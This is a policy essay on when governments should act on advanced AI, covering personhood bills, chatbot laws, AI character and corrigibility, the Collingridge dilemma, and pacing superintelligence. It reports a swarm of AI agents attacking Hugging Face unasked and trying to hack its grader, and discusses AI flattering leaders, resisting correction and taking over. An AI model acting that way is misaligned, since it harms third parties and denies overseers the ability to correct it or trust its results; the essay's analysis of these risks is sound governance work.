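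Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill against AI personhood, wants to stop companies from blaming their AI for accidents. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), he gave the example of a self-driving car crash and said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. By the test, he is right that liability can't wait, because self-driving cars are already on the roads. But a legislature can make companies pay for accidents without ruling on whether AI could ever be conscious.

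Ohio's H.B. 469 would both declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or running a company (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). The directors of the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, writing in News From The States, object that this would "rule on a question of metaphysics" and set a precedent for other places. The bill went to a House committee in October 2025, and FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025) records no vote on it.

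A legislature can repeal an ordinary law, so The Regulatory Review goes too far when it claims that every such law closes the question permanently. But somebody has to want the repeal, and AI systems that can't own property, sue or vote would have little means of pressing for it. An expiry date on the part about consciousness would solve much of this problem while leaving the liability rule in place. Maynard might not object, since he called his own proposals "starting spots".

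### The character of AI systems

People who leave a decision to be made with AI advice have to choose the AI's character first. If they asked a superintelligence what character it should have, its answer would depend on the character it already had.

AI companies make this choice partly through published rules for how their systems should act, including when instructions or principles conflict. OpenAI calls its rules a model spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an AI system that has orders both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the president. If the president orders something that may be unconstitutional, the system's response depends on how sure it must be before it refuses. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the order is unconstitutional, it will refuse with a threshold of 50% but obey with a threshold of 95%. A low threshold could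 paralyse a government during a real emergency, while a high one could help a president stage a coup. If nobody chooses the threshold, the system will still refuse or obey as a by-product of its training.

An AI's character also matters when nobody is planning a coup. It could help a politician with whatever serves his own interests, or only with aims that benefit the public. It could confirm what he believes or encourage him to question it. MacAskill compares a president whose advisers have good moral character with one surrounded by yes-men. If leaders consult AI on most decisions during an intelligence explosion, even a slight tendency to flatter could affect hundreds of those decisions.

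Rules written today are less certain to last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims only that early norms could carry over to superintelligent advisers. A company can rewrite its rules quickly, and a powerful customer might demand a more obedient AI system. Public expectations may be harder to change than written rules. If people were used to AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, a government would attract attention by asking for one that would help.

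MacAskill would like AI systems to try to find out what is good, rather than have all their values settled now. A system with a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning may correct its mistake, while a system with slightly wrong values is more likely to try to preserve them. He doubts that companies will build such systems, since companies want predictable systems that avoid controversy. He also admits that this aim can conflict with *corrigibility*, which means letting people correct the system, because a system that trusts its own moral judgement may not let anyone change it.

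People can leave decisions about an AI system's moral outlook until later if the system is corrigible (open to correction), because they can revise that outlook when they know more. But corrigibility also helps anyone who seizes control of the system. It would be reasonable to decide now on a few things the system should firmly refuse to do, such as helping anyone take power illegally, and to leave the rest of its moral outlook open to revision.

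Until recently, companies made nearly all these choices themselves. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a law that lists about a dozen kinds of "unsafe" behaviour by companion chatbots towards users under 18. Boston 25 News reports that they include flattery and encouraging a child to keep secrets (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The state's attorney general can sue developers who break the law, and penalties can include shutting a chatbot down. California passed a law in September that requires developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. Analyst Justine Gluck says New York's law goes beyond disclosure and regulates the design of chatbots, but she finds several of its categories vague.

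Both laws establish that a legislature may regulate how an AI system treats people, as well as the errors it makes. Neither law is about advising presidents, but flattery is as much a fault in an AI system that advises a minister as in one that acts as a child's companion.

New York's law may also affect the debate about digital minds. Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the law bars chatbots from leading a child to believe that they are alive or experience "human emotions". This is a sensible protection for children, but if legislators extended it to adults and researchers, developers would have a legal reason to train systems to deny having feelings, whether or not the denial was true.

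### If alignment or foresight fails

Most of this preparation is useful only if people can align superintelligence, or at least remain in control of it. Someone who thinks both are practically impossible will see space law as a distraction from preventing superintelligence. If there is a 50% chance that people lose control, a space treaty has about half the expected value it would otherwise have. If the chance is 90%, it has a tenth, which might still justify paying a few lawyers but not taking researchers away from alignment.

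Some measures could even make a loss of control more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that giving AI systems rights might help those systems take over, and that concern for their welfare might rule out some alignment methods. Work on the character of AI systems may be valuable even if alignment partly fails. MacAskill suggests that an AI system that cared somewhat about people might take over without violence and leave people a flourishing society on Earth.

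Another worry, which MacAskill and Moorhouse raise themselves, is that people know too little about what is coming. They argue that in 1925, even someone trying hard could not have foreseen many of the main problems of the next hundred years. Nobody could have written sensible rules for nuclear weapons, for example, because physicists had not yet discovered fission.

Governments have made some useful preparations. In June 1925 they signed the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war and is still in force, although several countries have broken it. They were responding to a danger they had already seen, since poison gas was used in the First World War. The Outer Space Treaty shows more foresight, because diplomats agreed on it two years before anyone walked on the Moon. Both treaties rely mainly on broad prohibitions, which may age better than detailed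 rules. But broad prohibitions can also fail. In 1928 governments signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact, which renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and the Second World War began 11 years later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should favour measures that help in many possible futures, such as better advice for officials, and specific steps that look good in most of those futures. A temporary ban on interstellar probes fits this description better than a plan for dividing up the galaxies.

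### The decisions sorted

The table applies the four questions on the assumption that people remain in control. "Partly now" means that a temporary rule or some early research is needed now and the rest can wait.

| Decision | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to search harder for drug candidates by hand | Later | AI would soon find far more, so the benefit is mostly short-term |
| Rules for molecule-by-molecule manufacturing | Later | The technology will probably come after good advice, though a few experts should start now |
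| Whether settlement probes may leave the solar system without wide agreement | Now | The first launch could close the question, and a ban costs little today |
| Who gets the distant galaxies | Later | Nothing is lost by waiting if nobody has taken them |
| Who may mine the Moon and asteroids | Partly now | Negotiators hope to agree on principles by 2027, and early rules tend to last |
| Who pays when an AI system causes harm | Now | AI systems are already causing accidents and disputes |
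| Whether AI systems can be conscious | Later | Nobody knows, and liability law doesn't need an answer |
| Basic welfare standards for AI systems | Partly now | Any suffering would happen during the wait |
| Property and contract rights for AI systems | Partly now | Businesses may want them soon, but the effect on safety is unclear |
| Votes for AI systems | Later | A mistaken grant would be very hard to reverse |
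| When an AI system must refuse an order | Now | A power grab could come before superintelligent help |
| The full moral outlook of AI advisers | Partly now | Leaders will need honest advice early, but people can revise the rest if the systems remain correctable |
| Secure AI advice for officials | Now | Approval and training may take longer than the warning |

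## Acting early or waiting for evidence

A government may have to make a decision before it knows how to make it well, a difficulty that people who study technology policy have long recognized. The fifth premise is that acting early on such decisions does more good than harm.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma is named after David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University who described it in 1980. As Chesterman (2023) summarises it, people can control a technology in its early stages, but they know too little about the harm it will do to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become slow and expensive. In the early 1900s, for example, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised. Smog and car-dependent suburbs appeared decades later, after planners had laid out whole cities for driving.

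More early research cannot remove the dilemma entirely. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become clear only as companies build products and people use them widely. Widespread use also makes the technology hard to change.

A singularity would make the dilemma worse. Suppose a technology's harms become visible five years after its launch, and the technology becomes hard to change after 15. A legislature that takes three years to pass a law has ten years to act. If everything except the legislature moves ten times as fast, the legislature has only one year, and its law arrives two years late.

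One advantage AI has over the motor car is that a government can withdraw a model quickly. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that took a frontier model off the world market. But such an order works only while the developer controls every copy and other organisations can manage without the model.

In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) wanted to solve the problem through decisions that people could reverse or correct, rather than through better forecasts. People would then keep some control of a technology even after it had spread. For instance, a hospital that adopts AI diagnosis could keep enough trained doctors to be able to switch the system off.

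Chesterman argues that governments nearly always regulate a new technology eventually, so the real question is when. China adopted laws in 2021 and 2022 that followed principles similar to the European Union's, although many people had expected it to leave AI companies alone.

### Which work gains from an early start

The best time to start also depends on the kind of work. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), gives one reason to wait and several to begin early. He calls the reason to wait nearsightedness, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that another kind mattered more, or that companies would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much if done immediately rather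 than later.

Other work loses value if delayed. A movement heading in the wrong direction should find out before it has spent most of its effort. People can use their training for longer if they get it early in their careers. Recruits can bring in more recruits, so an hour of early recruitment could lead to a hundred hours of work later. But a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. Ord thought early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much as the same work done later.

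Ord's last reason for starting early is that some projects have stages that must be done in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. He was least sure about this reason. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

Hiring officials who understand AI is a better early step for governments than writing a detailed safety standard for the systems of 2035. The officials will be useful whatever those systems are like, but the standard may cover the wrong features.

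When Ord wrote, the median expert in a survey of 174 gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He recommended about a decade of general preparation, followed by more research on specific risks. That decade ended in 2024, so his argument now supports work on specific risks much more strongly than it did then.

In a postscript, Ord added a reason, which he credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt, for doing some specific work early even when the danger is probably far off. Suppose ten people work on a problem today and a thousand will work on it in 15 years. One more person adds 10% to the effort if the danger comes now, but only 0.1% if it comes later. If progress depends on the percentage added, and the chance of early danger is 10%, preparing for it is worth 0.1 × 10%, or 1%. Preparing for the later danger is worth 0.9 × 0.1%, or 0.09%. The extra person is therefore more useful preparing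 for the early danger, even though it is less likely, because so few people are working on it.

Ord returned to the subject in 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His median date is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, but his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away. He thinks this uncertainty probably won't go away until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be possible. Policymakers should not rule out an early date because it is unlikely, just as a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should not assume that it won't.

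Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is also a reason not to abandon slow projects. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is a one in five chance of transformative AI in that time, so writing one keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He thinks governments prepare too little for early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may neglect the possibility that it comes late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building a community of AI safety researchers in China. This would probably take a long time, so people can't put off starting until long timelines are confirmed.

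### Saving money for a better moment

In Wiblin, Lempel and Harris's interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* (2020), the Oxford economist Philip Trammell argues for waiting much longer. American shares have returned over 7% a year on average for a century. At that rate, money doubles about every ten years and grows roughly a thousandfold in a hundred. Like MacAskill, Trammell expects later donors to know more. Anyone who spends now needs a reason that outweighs both advantages.

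Trammell uses land to illustrate the advantage of patience. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying the land outright, so a patient buyer who lets someone else have the land for the first century pays only about 10% of the full price to own it from then on.

But long-lived funds can lose everything. Trammell gives the example of waqfs, charitable trusts in Islamic law. He says they came to own a large part of the economies of Egypt and the Ottoman Empire and carried out their founders' wishes well enough, but were eventually lost to confiscation or the First World War.

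The schedule for spending also depends on what other people fund. In the simplest version of the model in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024), impatient donors pay for everything at first and patient donors pay for everything later. A patient donor who sees others spending heavily today therefore has another reason to save, as long as there will be time to spend the money later.

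A singularity puts that period in doubt. Suppose savings grow by 7% a year, but each year there is a 10% chance of a singularity that makes them useless. Their expected value is multiplied each year by 1.07 × 0.9, or 0.963, so it falls by almost 4% a year. Ord's one-in-five chance over five years is equivalent to about 4.4% a year, and at that risk the expected value still rises by about 2% a year. The case for saving is then much weaker, but it holds if donors can do as much good with each dollar later as they can now. Trammell himself agreed that if transformative AI is coming soon, donors have a fleeting opportunity that they should not miss. He added that AI could instead make saving more attractive by raising returns or making property more secure.

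Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modeled this choice and tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. At the time they were spending at most 3%. In most cases, though, the best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest.

MacAskill now thinks large donors should hold back most of their money until the intelligence explosion is under way. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson suggest that investments might grow 10 to 100 times by then, and that AI workers would remove the shortage of good staff that now limits what charities can do. This is compatible with his call for immediate preparation, since some of it costs little. MacAskill also worries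 that charities may learn to spend well only through years of practice, which AI labour cannot shorten.

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from the charitable funding platform Manifund, relies on the same worry. MacAskill had estimated in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30% to 50%. It notes that many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow too. In its example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's funding. If everybody's investments grow tenfold, the same donor will have $10 billion, but total funding will be a trillion dollars a year, and the donor could provide only 1% of it. Manifund also doubts that human donors will still have much influence once AI systems can run a foundation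 for them.

Unlike an investor, whose money can grow in the meantime, a parliament that passes no AI law this year does not gain the power to pass more next year. It gains mostly information by waiting.

### When a rule should come before the evidence

The value of that information depends on the odds. Suppose a government is considering a rule against a danger that may not exist. If the danger is not real, the rule would do 10 units of harm. There is a 20% chance that the danger is real, in which case it would do 100 units of harm. If the government waits, it will learn the truth, but with probability *L* it will learn too late to prevent the harm.

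Acting now loses 10 in the 80% of cases in which the danger is unreal, which is 8 on average. Waiting loses 100 only if the danger is real and the truth comes too late, so on average it loses

0.2 × *L* × 100 = 20*L*.

Acting now is better when 20*L* is more than 8, which means *L* is above 40%. If making the rule easy to repeal halves its cost to 5, acting now loses only 4 and the threshold falls to 20%.

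The example leaves out the rule's cost when the danger is real, but including it raises the threshold only to about 44%. The example also assumes that a rule written early works as well as one written later, which matters more. If the early rule prevents only half the damage, and the government can strengthen it when the truth becomes known in time, acting now loses 8 + 10*L* and is better than waiting only when *L* is above 80%.

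| Assumptions | Acting now is better when *L* is above |
|---|---|
| Original example | 40% |
| The rule costs 5 because it is easy to repeal | 20% |
| The chance that the danger is real is 50% | 10% |
| The chance that the danger is real is 10% | 90% |
| The early rule prevents only half the damage | 80% |
| The early rule prevents less than 40% of the damage | Never |

The last row illustrates Collingridge's dilemma with numbers. If people understand a danger so poorly that an early rule would mostly miss it, they should wait, even if waiting means they will certainly act too late, because the early rule would do more harm than it prevented.

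Repeal also has to work in practice. If a legislature is only 50% likely to repeal a useless rule, the rule's average cost is 7.5 and the threshold is 30%. The kind of expiry date MacAskill proposes would help, but it would also give companies a regular chance to lobby against a rule that is working.

If Ord is right that the uncertainty will last until a singularity happens, *L* is high for dangers that come with the singularity itself, at least for rules that take years to write. *L* is lower for dangers that give some warning, such as job losses that build up over several years.

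### Lowering the cost or the damage

In *Beneficial Precaution*, the law professor Edward Rubin asks what policymakers should do when they can't follow a technical dispute among experts. Some specialists think a singularity, which he defines as the point at which machines design, build and operate other machines, is imminent, and others call it science fiction. Rubin proposes measures that would reduce the harm if the believers are right and that would bring immediate benefits, or do little harm, if they are wrong.

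Rubin takes climate change as his model. Specialists disagreed about it for around three decades, and governments could have used that time to build public transport and develop renewable energy, which would have been useful in any case. For a singularity, he proposes retraining unemployed people for service jobs, spending more on the arts, and having schools prepare children for leisure as well as work.

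In the worked example, a measure that pays for itself is worth taking however small *L* is, so Rubin's argument is hard to fault on that point. But retraining deals with only one effect of AI, whereas renewable energy reduces the cause of climate change. Rubin mainly fears that mass unemployment would destroy democracy, and little on his list would help against AI systems that nobody can control. An early measure that does nothing about a danger belongs in the last row of the table.

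In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when researchers invent them quickly. They recommend building resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, for instance through stronger computer security. They oppose attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands, partly because this would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

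Resilience weakens the case for an early rule. If it cuts the damage in the example from 100 to 50, the loss from waiting falls to 10*L*, and acting now is better only when *L* is above 80%. How much resilience helps depends on the danger. Hospitals can recover from a cyberattack and be better prepared for the next one. If AI systems or a small group took permanent control of a country, it could not recover. Narayanan and Kapoor's position therefore depends heavily on their forecast that change will be slow enough for people to learn from early failures.

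### Starting with a rough version

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, would rather improve rules for AI while using them. He observes that nuclear regulators deal with a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor core, while AI might do almost anything a human mind can do. To assess even one danger, such as help with biological weapons, a company would have to know which weapons AI can help with, which people it would help, and how to test for this. There are no past cases to study, because the systems don't exist yet. He thinks good answers could take decades.

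Some people want to stop AI development until there is more evidence, and others want to delay regulation until then. Karnofsky finds both options unappealing because the wait could be so long. He suggests handling safety rules the way software companies handle products, by releasing them early and then revising them. His main example is the *if-then commitment*, in which a company promises to add specific protections if a model shows a specific dangerous ability. Google DeepMind called its 2024 set of commitments exploratory and said it expected to change them considerably. Karnofsky suggests that critics worry less about whether such a document is rigorous and more about how often the company revises it.

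This fits Collingridge's advice and means that poor rules are improved sooner. It also relies on the goodwill of whoever does the revising, since a company that can easily improve its policy can also easily weaken it, as some later did. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a way to limit this reliance. As Görgen describes his plan, an industry-funded body would examine frontier models up to 30 days before their release. The process would be voluntary at first and compulsory once it had proved robust.

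### When the evidence arrives

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes his change of mind. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, AI companies could see that serious dangers might come, but they did not know what form these would take or how to test for them, so detailed laws would probably have missed the main risks. Anthropic had seen this in its own voluntary policy. He writes that if a company fixes a list of safety requirements in advance, the ones that matter very little may well take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. A company can revise its list much more easily than a legislature can revise a law.

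Anthropic therefore supported laws that require companies to disclose information. Amodei thinks that the evidence has now arrived, mainly from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much frontier AI could do in cyberattacks. He wants independent experts to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He compares this to how the United States certifies aircraft. Stricter measures might follow if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but in June he thought it was too soon for them. By September he was also arguing for pacing.

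Part of Amodei's argument is that institutions are slow. Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks even the measures now under discussion are at least a year behind the technology. He applies the same reasoning to medicine, where he fears regulators will delay good treatments. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the approval process. He suggests that agencies decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept a computer simulation in place of an animal test, so that they can switch quickly once the simulations are good enough. Little work would be wasted if the simulations never reached that standard.

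Amodei's account partly supports waiting, because lawmakers in 2026 can name four dangers they could not have described so precisely in 2023. However, the decisive evidence was a finished model that already had the dangerous ability. With cyberattacks, there was still time to respond, but there may be no time if the first clear evidence of a loss of control is an actual loss of control. Amodei also runs a company that his proposal would regulate, and Görgen complains that the industry's leaders are designing the institutions that will govern them.

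In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement organised by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. As Görgen reports, it says AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. It calls for governments and industry to start building institutions that steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them.

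The signatures show that many economists no longer regard this speed as far-fetched, but not that any particular measure is better than waiting. Görgen notes that the statement doesn't specify who should pay for the safeguards or control the institutions it calls for. He adds that it treats the world economy as a single unit, although a few companies in two countries would collect most of the gains while job losses would spread everywhere. In terms of the worked example, the economists put a high value on what is at stake but don't estimate the cost of a rule, how well it would work, or the chance of being too late.

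### Early laws

Several governments have already acted. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, to document how they built them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

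The Act's history illustrates nearsightedness. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, classified AI systems by their use, such as hiring or policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during negotiations. If they had passed the first draft quickly, the law would have largely left out the technology at the centre of today's debate. The final version is easier to correct. It presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law.

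New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Amodei groups it with Illinois' SB 315, which he says passed in early 2026, and California's SB 53 as transparency laws. He says such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report critical incidents, but leave decisions about what is safe enough until later. It is too early to know whether any of these laws prevent harm.

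Disclosure imposes little burden, but on its own it prevents very little. It is useful mainly because it may reveal the truth sooner. In the worked example with *L* at 50%, acting now loses 8 and waiting loses 10. Suppose a disclosure law adds a loss of 1 whether or not the danger is real, and lowers *L* to 30%. Passing the law and then waiting loses 1 + 20 × 0.3 = 7, which is less than acting now or waiting without the law.

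This works only if somebody can act on the disclosures. If New York's officials received an alarming report within 72 hours but had to wait three years for a law that let them respond, *L* would hardly change. The European Commission would not have to wait, because the AI Act already lets it demand that developers restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and fine developers that refuse.

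## Whether to build superintelligence, and how fast

The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but somebody still has to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence, and how soon. People who agree on how dangerous it would be can disagree about this, because the answer depends on whose interests they count. Future generations would lose almost nothing if superintelligence came 20 years later, provided it came safely, but many people now alive would die before they could benefit from it.

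### Future people and living people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written the best-known paper on each side. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. The cluster of galaxies around our own contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, a century's delay would prevent about 10²³ lives, or tens of trillions every second.

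Bostrom concluded from this that preventing extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would waste less than 1% of the time available, whereas extinction would waste all of it. For someone who wants as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

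The result depends on the future being very long. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% a century forever, as in one of Thorstad's cases, humanity could expect to last only five more centuries after surviving this one. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then justify about five years of delay.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers what would be best for people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence ended ageing, and people then died only as often as healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries do now, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, building it immediately would increase average life expectancy if the chance that it killed everyone was below about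 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

That figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Waiting for safer methods may be better than either. Leaving out most of Bostrom's refinements, suppose that a fraction *m* of people die each year and that the risk of extinction from superintelligence is *p* now and *p′* next year. Waiting a year is better for them if

*p* − *p′* > *m* × (1 − *p′*).

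The table applies this to three groups of living people and applies Bostrom's 2003 reasoning to everyone who might ever live. It assumes the risk is 20% today.

| Whose interests count | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| People aged 80, about 5% of whom die each year | 4 percentage points |
| The average living person (0.75%) | 0.6 points |
| People aged 25 (0.1%) | 0.08 points |
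| Everyone who might ever live, if the future lasts five centuries | About 0.2 points |
| Everyone who might ever live, if it lasts a billion years | About a ten-millionth of a point |

For an 80-year-old, waiting another year to build superintelligence is worthwhile only if safety research is going extremely well. A 25-year-old should wait for much smaller improvements in safety, and on this question their interests are closer to those of future generations than to those of the 80-year-old.

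A short delay in launching superintelligence is easy to justify even if only living people count, but a long one is not. About half of the people alive today would die during a 50-year delay. Cutting the risk of being killed by superintelligence from 20% to zero would not make up for those deaths, because each person who died waiting would have had an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch.

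In Bostrom's models, the best course is often to move quickly until a highly capable system exists, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Safety researchers can learn more from a finished system than from guesses about one. But during the pause, the developer would have to leave the most valuable technology in the world idle while its rivals caught up. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

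The 97% figure also depends on superintelligence nearly abolishing death. If it only doubled the 40 years the average person has left, the threshold would be 50%.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches more cautious answers in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), where the main benefit is wealth. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years to use advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate *g* and brings a risk *δ* that everyone dies. Society should stop when one more year's growth is worth no more than the risk that comes with it, which happens when

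*v*(*c*\*) = *g*/*δ*.

Here *c*\* is the level of consumption at which to stop, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by the value of a year's consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 in the United States today. With growth *g* of 10% a year and a risk *δ* of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 10, which is higher than *v*, so society should begin. *v* rises as people grow richer, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

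How soon this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at γ = 3 a quarter as much.

| γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
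| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Depending on γ, the same growth rate and annual risk justify either a one-in-three gamble with human survival or an experiment of a few years. If the annual risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is already below 6, so society should never begin, whatever the value of γ.

Even unlimited wealth doesn't always justify a large risk, because people who already live comfortably would be risking their lives for luxuries they hardly need. If a singularity made everyone infinitely rich overnight, people in the model would accept almost any risk at γ = 1, but no more than 14% at γ = 2 and 8% at γ = 3.

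Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra purchases do. This explains most of the difference between his results and Bostrom's. Someone who expects AI to bring mainly cheaper goods should accept far less risk than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

The simple model leaves out safety research, so waiting never lowers *δ*. It also assumes that society can stop using AI on the chosen date.

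### Prohibition

The most restrictive proposals would prohibit building superintelligence until certain conditions are met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable. Hinton and Bengio were among the first to sign.

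Other campaigners want to ban one method of building superintelligence, recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people demanded such a ban outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day the company's shares began trading in November 2026. Under such a ban, companies could still build superintelligence more slowly, with people doing the research.

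An international ban on superintelligence would have to cover every country able to train it. Governments could track advanced chips and inspect one another's data centres, but a fixed limit on computing power would become less effective over time. If algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, one data centre could do after five years what would have taken nearly 100 of the same size at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or extend the ban to research on algorithms.

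Under a prohibition, people would also go without whatever the forbidden systems could have done for them, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might leak secrets. A regime with the power to monitor all large-scale computing could abuse that power. Supporters of a prohibition think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous than all of this.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks a halt is "both infeasible and undesirable". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

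Only the first of these reasons concerns rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, wants Amodei to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause that bound every relevant country. The dispute is about enforcement if he would, and about whether anyone can make superintelligence safe if he would not. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes it can be made safe.

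Mowshowitz thinks the alternatives to prohibition mostly end with AI in charge. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he argues that AI companies have no stable plan for keeping people in control of systems much more intelligent than they are. He discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to have well-aligned AI systems monitor other AI systems and stay ahead of them. Mowshowitz says that even this would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

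### Amodei's case for pacing

Pacing means slowing development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In an open letter, employees of AI companies asked governments to pace frontier development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, discusses the letter. The most detailed proposal comes from Amodei, whose own company would have to comply with it.

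In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that two developments had changed his mind by September. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program grading their work. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

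He had seen little sense in earlier calls for a pause. The models of 2023 could not deceive people or act on their own very much, so he writes that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment.

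By the earlier formula, a two-year delay benefits the average living person if it cuts a 20% risk by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Amodei expects a much larger cut. If he is right about what researchers could do with the time, the delay would benefit future people and most living ones. The exceptions are mainly the old and the seriously ill.

The September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed by companies and governments in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recalls that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed it within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia disagreed.

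On 30 November Amodei followed it with an outline for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a full account of its five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
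2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block release, training or internal use.
3. Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A much more capable model would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before it could help improve the next frontier models. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
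5. Regulators could block models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. The essay leaves the levels to an expert agency.

The first three principles build on what Amodei had asked for in June or September. The fourth would, for the first time, limit how fast AI can contribute to its own development.

### What a waiting period does

Amodei accepts that AI already helps with AI research and will continue to. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement by giving people time to study each new model first, and he likens the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

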